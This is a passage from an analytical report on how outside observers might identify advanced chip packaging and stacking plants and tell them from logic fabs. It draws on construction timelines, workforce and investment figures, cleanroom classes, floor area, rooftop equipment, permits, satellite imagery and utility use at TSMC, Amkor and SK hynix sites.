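| TSMC Chiayi, Plant 2 | Packaging, Taiwan | June 2024 or later | Second half of 2025 | June 2026 | 24 or fewer |
| TSMC Chiayi, Plant 1 | Packaging, Taiwan | May 2024 | 2026 | Due 2027, possibly earlier | 32–43 if 2027 |
| Amkor Peoria, first phase | Packaging, US | October 2025 | Building due mid-2027 | Due early 2028 | 27–29 |
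| SK hynix West Lafayette | Stacking, US | August 2026 (ceremony) | Cleanroom due October 2028 | Due second half of 2029 | 35–40 |

Chiayi's Plant 2 reached production at least a year sooner than Fab 22's first phase, which appears to support the claim, but much of that lead has little to do with packaging.

TSMC built quickly partly because customers wanted more packaging than it could supply. When it chose Chiayi in March 2024, it planned to start building in May and reach mass production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Delving into TSMC's planned CoWoS packaging plants in Chiayi* (2024). That would have taken 44 to 55 months, longer than Fab 22 took, but TSMC beat the plan by well over a year. Plant 1 is the same kind of plant on the same site, but after the archaeological delay its January schedule was about as long as a logic fab's.

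The time between the start of construction and the arrival of the first tools varies widely even among logic fabs. TSMC began building Fab 20, in Hsinchu, and Fab 22 in the same month, but the first tools arrived after 17 months at Fab 20 and 25 months at Fab 22. Plant 2 at Chiayi, a packaging plant, took at most 18 months. The shell of a packaging plant may therefore take several months less to build than that of a logic fab, or just as long.

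A packaging plant is more likely to save time after the tools arrive, because its process has fewer steps to adjust. Fab 22's first phase needed 11 to 13 months for this stage, and Plant 2 needed 6 to 11. However, Fab 22 was also starting a generation of chip that TSMC had never made in volume. At Fab 22's second phase, TSMC finished moving in the equipment in August 2025 and planned to start production eight to ten months later, in the second quarter of 2026. Plant 2 is also not a straightforward example of a CoWoS plant, because TrendForce reported that it would begin with a different packaging method for iPhone processors.

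Comparing plants across countries exaggerates the difference in build times. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about a year longer than Fab 22, although both are logic fabs. Construction Dive reported that Amkor expects its plant in Peoria, a short distance from TSMC's site, to be complete in mid-2027 and producing in early 2028. That would be far quicker than TSMC's fab, but Amkor's schedule is still a forecast. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) still expected its first Arizona fab to start producing in 2024, 33 to 44 months after work began. On that schedule, the fab would have taken four to seventeen months longer than Amkor expects its plant to take. Amkor's production date has already slipped a little from the end of 2027, the target on NIST's page about the project.

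A long construction schedule reveals little about the building itself, because a shell can stand for years while its owner waits for equipment, subsidies or customers. TSMC began its second Arizona fab in February 2022 and once expected production there in 2026. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), the company will now move tools in during the fourth quarter of 2026, nearly five years after work started.

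It seems that a packaging plant can be built up to about a year faster than a logic fab in the same country, but sometimes it is no faster. SK hynix's stacking plant, at 35 to 40 months from its ceremony, is on a schedule similar to Fab 22's.

For an observer, losing a year of warning matters more than having fewer images. Sentinel-2 would pass about 146 times over 24 months and about 225 times over 37. If cloud ruined two of every three passes, 49 and 75 usable images would remain, and radar on a twelve-day cycle would add 61 and 94. Either set is enough to catch every outdoor stage. It is harder to work out what the building is for before production starts, and a quicker schedule leaves less time to do so.

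### Workforces and money

NIST's environmental assessment estimates an operating workforce of 3,250 at TSMC's three Arizona fabs, but *TSMC Arizona*, NIST's summary of the subsidy award, gives almost twice as many, about 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs.

The traffic estimates in the assessment suggest why. They put daily travel to the site in 2029 at 3,750 TSMC employees and 2,400 vendors' staff, or 6,150 people. The larger jobs figure probably includes the vendors' staff and the smaller one leaves them out, but this is an inference, and "direct" jobs usually exclude contractors. The remaining difference of 500 may be office staff, whom the traffic estimate includes. A count of cars would include both TSMC's employees and the vendors' staff without distinguishing them.

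Amkor's figures, by contrast, changed because the company kept enlarging its plans. When NIST announced Amkor's subsidy in December 2024, the company planned to spend about $2 billion and create 2,000 manufacturing jobs. At the groundbreaking in October 2025, Amkor (2025) described a $7 billion campus with up to 3,000 jobs and over 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres) of cleanroom in two phases. In September 2026, Amkor raised the plan to about $12 billion, more than 3,500 employees and 93,000 square metres of cleanroom. The first phase accounts for 33,000 square metres. Amkor expects to start building the other 60,000 in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

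NIST's figure of 14,500 wafers a month is for the original, much smaller plan. The finished campus should have considerably more capacity, so the reference case would probably use well under half of it.

The next table compares jobs with investment and cleanroom area. For TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, it uses the totals TSMC (2022) announced for eight phases, with investment converted at about 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar.

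| Site | Investment, $ billion | Operating jobs | Jobs per $ billion | Jobs per 1,000 m² of cleanroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, three fabs (logic) | 65 | 3,250 or 6,000 | 50 or 92 | – |
| TSMC Fab 18 (logic) | 60 | 11,300 | 188 | 24 |
| TSMC Fab 22 (logic) | – | 7,000 | – | 25 |
| Amkor, 2024 plan (packaging) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Amkor, 2025 plan | 7 | 3,000 | 429 | 43 |
| Amkor, 2026 plan | 12 | 3,500 | 292 | 38 |
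| SK hynix West Lafayette (stacking) | 4 | 1,000 | 250 | – |

Packaging and stacking employ more people per dollar than leading-edge logic fabs, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which figures you use. Amkor's original plan had eleven times as many jobs per dollar as TSMC Arizona, even using the higher figure of 6,000 jobs for Arizona. Its current plan has about three times as many, and only one and a half times as many as Fab 18. Fab 18 is also the model for the Arizona fabs, so the gap between Fab 18 and Arizona comes from costs and counting methods rather than the kind of plant.

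Jobs per square metre of cleanroom are steadier. Both Taiwanese logic sites have about 25 per 1,000 square metres, and Amkor's last two plans have around 40. This ratio is also easier for an observer to estimate, because sharp images show roof area and parked cars. The evidence is still weak because it comes from only three sites, and cars are not always visible. In Arizona, for example, TSMC planned to cover about 4,000 parking spaces with solar panels.

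Construction workforces are harder to compare because the published figures count different things. NIST's figure of more than 20,000 construction jobs in Arizona covers everyone who works on the three fabs over the decade, while its figure of more than 2,000 for Amkor is the peak number under the original plan. Car parks and temporary site offices reflect only the number of people present on the same day. TSMC's totals of over 20,000 construction jobs at Fab 22 and 23,500 at Fab 18 average 4,000 and 2,900 per phase, but those jobs may not all exist at the same time.

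### Permits, hiring and traffic in an open country

In an open country, paperwork usually identifies the plant before images do. Phoenix rezoned TSMC's land in October 2020, six months before construction. The project needed more than 600 permits, for everything from the structure to hazardous materials. NIST's assessment gives the generation of chip planned for each fab and notes that TSMC sends its chips elsewhere for packaging, so an observer who has it doesn't need to work out the plant's type from its foundations.

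Other companies' permits add dated details. The county issued an air permit for the Linde gas plant in May 2022 and one for the backup generators in October 2023. In Taiwan, the Chiayi expansion had to pass an environmental assessment. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC's Planned Chiayi Advanced Packaging Hub Clears Major Hurdle* reported the assessment and the number of plants planned.

Job advertisements for specialists in extreme-ultraviolet lithography suggest a leading-edge fab or a memory fab, while a cluster of openings in wafer bumping, bonding and package testing suggests packaging or stacking. A company that starts hiring shift technicians probably expects tools soon. A single advertisement is weak evidence, because companies recruit at one site for work at another.

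Traffic indicates a plant's size better than its type. If a third of staff shared cars, TSMC's Arizona operations would generate about 4,900 trips a day. If all those trips used the state highway beside the site, traffic on it would rise by 19%. A packaging plant with as many workers would produce about the same increase.

Open records can still be wrong or contradictory, even for TSMC, one of the most closely watched companies in the world. In July 2026 the minister spoke of a third and fourth plant at Chiayi, while The Next Web reported that TSMC would add three. Qin and Yang, in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, agreed with the minister that only one plant had reached mass production. The accounts differ on how many plants were running and how many were coming.

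### What a closed country takes away

A state that controls its press and its records can withhold permits, environmental reviews, job figures and production dates, but satellites can still photograph the cleared land, the frame and the roof. SK hynix plans a fence up to two metres high around its site in Indiana, which will block some noise for neighbours but won't hide the construction from satellites.

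In a closed country, some of the dates in the schedule table would be unavailable. An observer could still work out the start of construction from images, perhaps more accurately than from announcements. The date the first tools arrived would usually be unknown. TSMC did not publicise the arrival of tools at Fab 22, but reporters found out anyway, and the city's mayor confirmed receiving an invitation. Observers would have few such chances to learn the date in a closed country. The start of production would also be unknown, unless the plant's heat, power use or traffic revealed it.

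Without permits, an observer mainly loses the ability to tell what a building is for. The observer still knows the size and age of a large industrial building and can see some tanks and cooling equipment, but many other buildings look similar. This affects packaging plants more than logic fabs, because a logic fab's heavier foundations and larger supporting plants still provide some evidence of its purpose. A packaging plant is harder to tell from an ordinary electronics factory without the paperwork. It also gives the observer less to find if the producer refits an existing building instead of constructing a new one.

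A closed state cannot control some records of its purchases because its suppliers are abroad. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that equipment was the main bottleneck in expanding advanced packaging, with long waits for vacuum machines that deposit thin metal films. Manufacturers of these machines know what they have sold and to whom, and their governments can ask them for this information. This works only while the producer buys from countries that cooperate, and an order placed through an intermediary may list the wrong address.

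## Telling a finished packaging plant from a logic fab and from other factories

Once a plant is finished, an observer sees only its exterior and has to infer what happens inside. Logic fabs need much cleaner air than most other factories, but this doesn't always distinguish them from advanced packaging plants. Packaging steps vary widely in how clean the air must be, and some now need air as clean as a fab's.

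### How clean each step has to be

Many companies still use an older American scale that counts particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger in a cubic foot of air. A cubic metre contains about 35 cubic feet, so Class 1 on the old scale allows about 35 particles per cubic metre. This matches the ISO Class 3 limit in TSI's *Meeting ISO 14644 Standards in Cleanrooms*. Each tenfold step on the old scale adds one ISO class, so Class 1,000 is ISO 6 and Class 10,000 is ISO 7.

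Most modern chip fabrication needs Class 1 cleanrooms, according to Semitracks (2022), which describes Class 10,000 as only slightly better than an ordinary office. Packaging contractors have traditionally worked in Class 10,000, as Rothrock (2026) writes in *Advanced Packaging at a Facility Crossroad*, and the March–April issue of Chip Scale Review (2023) gives the same level. By those figures, a traditional packaging plant's air has 10,000 times as many particles as a fab's.

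Interposer work probably needs a cleanroom somewhere between those of a logic fab and ordinary packaging. An old logic line can print silicon interposers, and its cleanroom will be cleaner than most packaging needs. For coarser wiring on polymer, Class 1,000 is a reasonable guess. *Strategic Deployment of Effective and Efficient Methodological Controls of Foreign Material Interference* (2025), a paper for a Philippine engineering symposium, describes a wafer-level line that runs at that class.

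Plants that attach chips with solder bumps can tolerate more dirt, because the bumps hold the two surfaces slightly apart. Small particles can sit in the gap without breaking the joint, as Patel, Xie and Koch (2024) explain in *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow*. HBM makers also join memory chips with bumps, but the gaps in a tall stack are only about 5 micrometres, which leaves less room for particles.

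Hybrid bonding removes the gap by joining copper pads on one chip directly to copper pads on another, with the insulating surfaces around them pressed flat together. According to Patel and colleagues, a particle one micrometre high leaves an unbonded patch 10 millimetres across. An HBM die is about 11 millimetres wide, so one such particle could ruin it.

Specialists disagree about how clean the air for hybrid bonding has to be:

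| Step | Cleanliness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | ISO 3 | Semitracks |
| Interposer wiring | About ISO 6, cleaner on an old logic line | Inference from similar work |
| Attaching chips with bumps | ISO 6–7 | Traditional packaging cleanrooms |
| Stacking memory with bumps | ISO 6–7 | Inference from the same joining method |
| Hybrid bonding | ISO 6 | Adeia (2023) |
| Hybrid bonding | ISO 6 or better | Rothrock |
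| Hybrid bonding | ISO 5 or better | Vardaman (2025), in *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* |
| Hybrid bonding | ISO 3 or better, with TSMC and Intel going to ISO 2 or 1 | Patel and colleagues |

ISO 6 allows 100,000 times as many particles in the same volume of air as ISO 1. Some of these figures probably describe the whole room and others the inside of the machine. The July–August 2023 issue of Chip Scale Review, for example, applies ISO 3 to the bonding machine. Adeia develops hybrid bonding for customers, so it has an interest in presenting the process as manageable for ordinary packaging companies.

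The disagreement matters to an observer mostly because of HBM. Vardaman lists HBM as a future use of hybrid bonding and reports that Samsung has demonstrated a sixteen-high stack made this way. With hybrid bonding, chips would have to be aligned to less than 0.3 micrometres instead of 3–10, and plants would need finer lithography machines. A stacking plant that adopted it would contain more of the equipment used in a fab but might look the same from the street.

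### What clean air does to the outside of a building

Satellites can't see most of the equipment that keeps a cleanroom's air clean, because it is indoors. According to Amkor (2025), filters at its planned packaging plant in Peoria will clean the incoming air, ceiling vents will push it down, and vents beneath the floor will collect it to be filtered and recirculated. Only air leaving the building will go through exhaust treatment.

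Cleaner rooms need more of this circulation. RF Essentials' *Manufacturing & Cleanroom*, a supplier's glossary, gives 60 to 100 air changes an hour for Class 1,000 and 300 to 500 for Class 100. A cleanroom of 10,000 square metres with a four-metre ceiling would therefore move 2.4 to 4 million cubic metres of air an hour at Class 1,000 and 12 to 20 million at Class 100. These figures are rough, but even a fivefold difference would be hard to see from above because nearly all of the extra air recirculates inside the building.

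The fresh-air intakes on the roof only have to replace air that leaks out or that exhaust fans remove. The amount of exhaust depends mainly on how many machines use acids, solvents and hazardous gases. A roof crowded with intakes and stacks therefore suggests a lot of chemical processing, but it doesn't indicate the cleanroom class.

Building height is a little more informative. A cleanroom needs space above the ceiling and below the floor to recirculate air, so its storey is taller than an ordinary factory's. But Amkor's plant also collects air under the floor, so a tall storey doesn't rule out a packaging plant.

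Packaging plants can have many storeys, too. P&T7, an HBM packaging and test plant that SK hynix is building in Cheongju, South Korea, will have three floors of packaging lines and seven floors of wafer testing. A leading-edge logic fab usually has only one or two main production floors, because its heaviest and most sensitive machines need very stable support. An observer who could count P&T7's storeys might therefore notice that it had unusually many for a logic fab. But cleanroom buildings often have few windows, so the observer may know only the total height.

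Giving a whole plant one cleanroom class would be misleading. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Facility Guidelines* allow clean areas in a single facility to range from Class 10 to Class 100,000, depending on the process.

### Land, buildings and cleanrooms

Companies publish three measures of size, and news reports often mix them up. Site area is all the land inside the boundary, including car parks and room for expansion. Building area can mean the ground a building covers or the total area of its floors. Cleanroom area is only the controlled production space, and in a multi-storey building it can be several times the roof area.

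| Plant | Kind | Site | Building | Cleanroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, three fabs | Logic | 457 ha | – | – |
| TSMC Fab 22, five phases | Logic | 79 ha | – | about 280,000 m² |
| TSMC Chiayi, first two plants | Packaging | – | – | 110,000 m² |
| TSMC Advanced Backend Fab 6 | Packaging | 14.3 ha | – | – |
| Amkor Peoria, 2024 plan | Packaging | 22 ha | – | over 46,500 m² |
| Amkor Peoria, 2025 plan | Packaging | 42 ha | – | over 70,000 m² |
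| SK hynix P&T7 | Stacking and test | 23 ha | – | 150,000 m² |
| SK hynix West Lafayette | Stacking | 54 ha | 40,000 m² | – |

FTV News' *TSMC's Advanced Packaging Plant No. 7 in Chiayi* (2026) gives the Chiayi cleanroom area. Jue's *Amkor Signs Preliminary Memorandum of Terms with U.S Dept. of Commerce* (2024) describes Amkor's earlier plan, and iConnect007's *Amkor Announces New Site for U.S. Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Facility* (2025) describes its larger site. For West Lafayette, SK hynix's *Project Overview* gives the land area, and Manufacturing Dive gives the size of the plant but doesn't specify whether that is its footprint or its total floor area. Both West Lafayette figures are planned sizes, since construction has barely started.

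Site area doesn't reveal the kind of plant, and it is also a poor guide to cleanroom area. P&T7 has 65 square metres of cleanroom per 100 square metres of land, Fab 22 has 35, and Amkor's 2025 plan has 17. The ratio depends on the price of land and how much of it the company wants to keep for later.

Cleanroom area doesn't distinguish packaging plants from logic fabs either. The two Chiayi plants average 55,000 square metres each, and each phase of Fab 22 has about 56,000. The industry's leading packaging plants are no longer small factories. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to spend USD13 billion on the world's largest HBM memory* calls P&T7 a campus-scale site and unusually large for packaging and test.

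Roof area is the easiest thing to measure from satellite images, but it can be a very misleading guide to capacity because cleanrooms can be stacked on several floors. P&T7's packaging lines average 20,000 square metres a floor and its test lines about 13,000. If the packaging and test lines stand side by side, a roof of 33,000 square metres would cover 150,000 square metres of cleanroom.

Chiayi also weakens one of the better clues from construction, the number of jobs per unit of cleanroom area. FTV News reports that the two plants there should create 2,500 direct jobs, or 23 per 1,000 square metres of cleanroom. That is slightly below the 24 or 25 at TSMC's logic fabs and far below the roughly 40 in Amkor's plans. Amkor's higher figure therefore probably has more to do with differences between the companies, or in what each one counts, than with packaging, so a full car park is poor evidence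 of which kind of plant it serves.

### Floor area for the reference case

Amkor's original plan for Peoria is the best basis for estimating floor area, because it includes both cleanroom area and output. It had 46,500 square metres of cleanroom for 14,500 wafers a month, or about 3,200 square metres per thousand wafers a month.

The reference case needs 7,100 interposer wafers a month, so its packaging plant would need

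7.1 × 3,200 ≈ 22,700 m²

of cleanroom, or 17,000 to 31,000 across the range of assumptions. On one floor, 22,700 square metres would make a square 150 metres on each side. On three floors, the sides would be 87 metres, which is an ordinary size for a warehouse.

This figure is probably too high. NIST says Amkor's plant would also process 3.7 million units a month through its assembly and test equipment. Even at sixteen interposers per wafer, 14,500 wafers would supply only 232,000 large packages, so most of those units must be other products, which take up part of the floor. However, Amkor described its cleanroom as *more than* 46,500 square metres, so using that area could make the figure too low.

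TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6 suggests that a packaging plant can be much denser. Dividing its 14.3 hectares by its announced capacity of about 83,000 wafers a month gives 1,700 square metres of land per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. At that density, the reference case would fit on 1.2 hectares. This density is based on land area rather than cleanroom area, and TSMC's capacity total includes simpler kinds of packaging, so it mainly indicates how compact a large, efficient plant could be.

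A comparison with TSMC's logic fabs requires an assumption about output. If a 56,000-square-metre phase of Fab 22 starts 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, it uses 1,900 to 2,800 square metres per thousand wafers a month.

| Plant | Cleanroom per thousand wafers a month | One million accelerators a year | One hundred thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant, from Amkor's plan | 3,200 m² | 22,700 m² | 2,300 m² |
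| Logic fab, with assumed output | 1,900–2,800 m² | 7,000–11,000 m² | 700–1,100 m² |
| Stacking plant, using Amkor's ratio | 3,200 m² | 71,000 m² | 7,100 m² |

The packaging plant in the reference case would therefore need two or three times as much cleanroom as the logic fab, although many people would expect the logic fab to need more. However, the logic fab also needs a floor of pumps and pipes under the cleanroom and much larger supporting buildings. Even its minimum set of machines would not fit in 700 square metres.

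The stacking figure, just under half of P&T7's cleanroom, is the weakest because neither of SK hynix's plants has a published output and the calculation uses a ratio taken from packaging. P&T7 will use 60% of its clean floor for testing wafers, so an estimate based only on bonding machines would be far too small. The amount of work in stacking is also uncertain. The April 2025 version of SK hynix's leaflet for West Lafayette residents gives stacking a tenth as many process steps as front-end production, rather than the fifth that the company has given elsewhere. Using a tenth would halve the reference stacking plant's workload, measured in steps.

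### What the roof and yard show

Outdoor equipment is more useful than floor area because it depends partly on the process. TSMC's Arizona site and SK hynix's plans for Indiana show how much the lists overlap:

| Feature | Logic fab | Packaging or stacking plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk gas | Suppliers' own plants on or beside the site, often with tall columns for separating air | Usually smaller, and tanks filled by lorry may be enough |
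| Chemical stores | Separate buildings for bulk chemicals, specialty gases and hazardous waste | Warehouses for cylinders and drums, with a chemical room inside the main building |
| Exhaust treatment | Scrubbers, thermal treatment and equipment that destroys fluorinated gases | Scrubbers, often with thermal treatment for solvents |
| Cooling towers | Large banks, with plumes in cool weather | Present, also with plumes |
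| Substation | Large and usually dedicated to the site | Often smaller, but a big plant may need a dedicated one |
| Water treatment | Several systems for different wastes, sometimes a separate reclamation plant | Ultrapure water supply and at least a first stage of treatment |

The difference is clearest in chemical waste. NIST lists separate systems in Arizona for neutralising acid, treating ammonia and fluoride, recovering sulphuric acid and dealing with a developer that fabs use in lithography. A second plant will treat organic and inorganic waste biologically and by other methods so that TSMC can reuse the water. SK hynix plans to treat its waste on site and then send it to a public treatment plant. From above, an observer might see a larger group of tanks and basins in Arizona but could not tell what they contain.

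A wastewater permit can reveal what a plant does. The pretreatment permit that SK hynix needs in Indiana will list regulated substances and their limits, which satellite images can't show. Even if the permit doesn't name the product, a list with copper and plating chemicals but little fluoride would suggest packaging or stacking.

Leading-edge fabs also need room for EUV lithography. An EUV machine makes light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin in a vacuum. The machine is heavy and tall, needs cranes for installation and maintenance, and uses hydrogen to keep its mirrors clean. The laser and many of the pumps usually go on the floor below. The building therefore needs a strong floor, extra headroom, and more power and cooling. A hydrogen supply in the yard and a tall production bay would be consistent with an EUV fab, but fabs also use hydrogen for older processes, and many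 factories have tall bays. The machine manufacturer's delivery records would be better evidence of whether the machines are there.

Looking for EUV machines can also miss a relevant fab. Chinese manufacturers make 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines that expose each wafer several times, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Some of these chips are processors for AI accelerators. A fab with no EUV machines could therefore still supply a violator.

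Companies reuse their own designs, so an observer can also compare a building with others from the same company. TSMC calls its method "copy exact", and NIST says it covers the buildings around the Arizona fabs as well as the fabs themselves. An analyst with good images of Fab 18 could use them to recognize fabs with a similar design. This comparison works much less well for a new producer, or for one that has had to adapt its design to an old building.

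### Could it be another kind of factory?

Several other industries also need clean air, chemicals and a lot of cooling, so an observer has to rule them out before calling a building a packaging plant. The comparison below uses the typical layout for each industry, but individual factories vary a lot.

| Factory | What it shares with advanced packaging | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Cleanrooms, bulk gas, scrubbers, water treatment | Very large floors and loading areas for sheets of glass |
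| Battery | Large air-handling units, cooling, solvent exhaust | Long coating lines, solvent recovery and very dry rather than very clean air |
| Solar cell | Acids, specialty gases, scrubbers, fluoride waste | Broad, low buildings and heavy traffic in glass and panels if assembly is on site |
| Ordinary chip assembly | Cleanrooms, bonding, moulding, plating and testing | Less ultrapure water and wafer processing, but often no clear external difference |

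Battery factories should be the easiest to rule out because coating electrodes uses a lot of solvent, and the equipment that recovers it tends to be large and separate from the main building. Solar-cell factories are harder to rule out because their acid and gas systems can resemble those of a chip fab, although a packaging plant would normally need less acid and gas.

Display factories are harder to tell from packaging plants because they have almost everything on the list for packaging. The two industries are also becoming more alike. Some packaging companies want to process rectangular panels instead of round wafers, which Rothrock says requires plants that combine chip-industry automation with practices from display making. TSMC has bought a former display factory for packaging, and an observer could tell from the outside what the building used to be, but not what it makes now.

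An advanced packaging plant is hardest to tell apart from an ordinary chip assembly plant. The same company may attach phone chips on one floor and mount accelerators on another, using the same loading docks, cooling towers and exhaust system. Advanced packaging probably adds scrubbers and water treatment for wafer work, but a plant that bumps wafers for phones has them too. Seeing HBM and interposers would settle the question, but they come and go in ordinary sealed boxes.

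These problems are easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a search of satellite images finds 500 large factories with air-handling units and cooling towers, and that five of them do CoWoS-class work. An analyst has a set of roof and yard features that correctly picks out 90% of the CoWoS-class plants and wrongly picks out 20% of the rest. The analyst would expect to select 4 or 5 of the right plants along with 99 others:

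4.5 / (4.5 + 99) ≈ 4%

Only about one in 23 of the selected buildings would be a CoWoS-class plant. The features would still help, because they cut the list from 500 buildings to about 104, and inspectors or intelligence agencies could then look for records on each one. The percentages are invented for the example, but in any search for a rare kind of factory, even a fairly good test of a building's purpose will wrongly select many others. Detecting the building is easier than determining what it is for.

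Logic fabs are harder to confuse with other factories than packaging plants are. A search that requires all of a big gas plant, several kinds of waste treatment and a large substation would exclude most ordinary factories. It would still include memory fabs, some display factories and older logic fabs, so the analyst would then have to find out which generation of chip the plant makes.

### Plants that analysts have identified from images

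The best-known recent case is a group of factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen in southern China. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that the Chinese technology company Huawei was the main force behind three advanced chip sites there. According to Asia Business Daily's *FT: Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen*, the Financial Times compared Planet Labs satellite images from 2022 and April 2025. The images showed a huge complex that had been under construction since 2022. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* adds that the factories share a distinctive style and were built quickly.

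The images showed where the buildings were, how large they were and roughly when they appeared. They could not show Huawei's role, so the Financial Times relied on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites. heise online notes that rumours of Huawei's involvement in building five chip plants had already appeared in 2023, so reporters probably had some idea of where to look before they bought images.

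According to heise online, Huawei runs one of the three sites and makes 7-nanometre processors for phones and AI there. SwaySure, a memory company, runs another, and the third belongs to SiCarrier, which mainly makes equipment for chip factories. If that account is right, neighbouring buildings in the same style house a logic fab, a memory business and an equipment maker. The shared style could be a clue to a common builder or backer, but it is not reliable evidence of a common product.

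Ownership was also hard to determine from official records. China's company registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company that the city of Shenzhen owns, according to Sinocities' *China's chip cities*. The US Commerce Department, however, lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis says it believes Huawei owns and operates the fabs in its network, and cites more than $9 billion of equipment purchases by the company. The dispute is over who controls the buildings, not whether they exist, so more images wouldn't resolve it.

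SemiAnalysis also says Huawei wants to own its memory and packaging operations as well as its logic fabs. But none of the three Guanlan sites was reported to be a packaging plant, so the case is only indirect evidence of how well analysts could find one.

Among HBM packaging plants, P&T7 is the closest example of one that outsiders anticipated from physical signs. SK hynix had bought a former LG factory site in Cheongju, and rumours of a new packaging plant began in June 2025 as it demolished the buildings there, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju* (2026). The company confirmed the plan in January 2026. A satellite could have recorded the demolition, but an empty plot in an industrial park could become almost anything. People drew the right conclusion because they knew that SK hynix owned the land and what the company needed.

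There appears to be no public case in which analysts found an undisclosed CoWoS-class or HBM plant from satellite images alone. That doesn't prove it is impossible, because the companies that build these plants usually announce them, seek subsidies and recruit staff in public, so analysts have had little reason to try. The Guanlan reporting suggests that finding a packaging plant a state wanted to hide would require images to locate and date candidate buildings, and information from people or purchase records to establish what was inside.

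## Estimating activity from electricity, heat, water and emissions

Once observers know what a building is for, they can try to estimate whether its machines are running, and how hard, from the electricity, fuel and water the plant takes in and the heat, wastewater and exhaust gas it gives off. Outsiders have some chance of measuring these flows because they cross the site boundary. The flows are a better guide to a plant's size than to the number of wafers it processes, and they are usually much smaller at a packaging plant than at a leading-edge logic fab.

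### What a logic fab uses

In its environmental assessment, NIST expected each phase of TSMC's Arizona site to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production, an average of 119 megawatts. Each phase would also burn 14,160 therms of natural gas a day, which releases heat at a rate of about 17 megawatts. The first phase would take 4.755 million US gallons (18,000 cubic metres) of city water a day and discharge 3.8 million gallons.

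TSMC planned a larger load for its third fab in Kaohsiung. Taiwan News reported in June 2024 that the fab would have a peak demand of 210 megawatts and use about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average:

1,800,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 205,000 kilowatts, or 205 megawatts

The average is therefore 98% of the peak. The annual figure is rounded, and if it were actually 1.75 billion, the average would be 95% of the peak. Either way, TSMC expected the fab to draw almost the same power day and night all year.

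A flat electricity load rules out a factory that works one shift, because that factory's load would peak each day and drop at weekends. The site could still be a data centre, or a packaging plant that runs around the clock, which would also have a fairly flat load.

Steady power use also makes output harder to estimate, because much of the equipment in a cleanroom runs whether or not wafers are moving. *A Practitioner of Green Power*, a chapter of TSMC's sustainability report for 2025, describes the company's backup units for the devices that burn waste gases from its machines. TSMC used to keep these units at 700 to 1,000°C in case the main ones failed. Switching 2,444 of them to a sleep mode saved 85 gigawatt-hours, an average of 9.7 megawatts over a year, without changing the number of wafers TSMC made.

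The ratio of power to output can also change quickly. TSMC says its 3-nanometre process made 50% more product per kilowatt-hour in its second year of volume production than in its first. An observer still using the first-year ratio would have underestimated the second year's output by a third.

### Why a stacking plant might need so much water

SK hynix's *SK & Project Overview* estimates that the company's stacking plant in West Lafayette will use 2.8 million gallons of water a day. That is 59% of the city water NIST expected for the first Arizona phase, yet SK hynix says that advanced packaging uses much less water than front-end production. Both can be true, because the daily totals don't account for output and may not count the same water.

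Sources disagree on what the Arizona figure measures. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* reports TSMC's statement that the first fab used about 4.75 million gallons a day, 65% of which was recycled. NIST treats almost the same number as water from the city. The table shows how much the comparison depends on which interpretation is used, assuming that SK hynix's figure is all fresh water.

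| Reading of the Arizona figure | Arizona, million gallons a day | West Lafayette as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All city water, as in NIST's assessment | 4.755 | 59% |
| Only the fresh part, if 65% is recycled | 1.66 | 168% |
| Total use, if the city water is only 35% of it | 13.6 | 21% |

NIST's reading fits its other numbers better, because a fab that took in only 1.7 million gallons of fresh water a day could not keep discharging 3.8 million. But TSMC expects its reclamation plant to open in 2028, and Axios reports that the city should eventually have to supply only about 4.2 million gallons a day for all three fabs, or 1.4 million each. A single logic fab would then take half as much city water as SK hynix's stacking plant.

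The comparison also depends on how many wafers each plant processes. If the Arizona phase starts 25,000 wafers a month, the middle of the range assumed earlier for a phase of Fab 22, West Lafayette would use less water per wafer than Arizona once it processed more than about 14,700 a month. If it processed 22,300 a month, like the reference stacking plant, it would use two-thirds as much per wafer. To use a fifth as much, it would have to process about 74,000 a month, nearly half of SK hynix's estimated HBM capacity in late 2025.

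That seems a lot for one new plant, so the 2.8 million gallons probably includes some spare capacity. SK hynix based the estimate on design criteria that were still under review. It also lists water uses that don't rise directly with the number of wafers, including cooling towers that keep the cleanroom's temperature and humidity steady. The site will house a research line as well.

TSMC's packaging plant in Longtan, Advanced Backend Fab 3, provides better evidence that packaging needs less water. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025), an audit under a voluntary standard, gives the plant's water consumption in 2024 as 2.37 litres per square centimetre of wafer. That is about 1,675 litres for a 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of 707 square centimetres. The audit compares the plant with a global semiconductor benchmark of 12.13 litres per square centimetre,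 about five times as much. The plant recycled 86% of its process water, which helps to explain its low consumption.

TSMC's own indicators cannot be compared directly because its *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* measures water per wafer at the Longtan packaging plant but per mask layer at its logic fabs. A mask layer is one pass through lithography with its own pattern, and a leading-edge wafer goes through dozens of them.

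### Converting emissions to electricity

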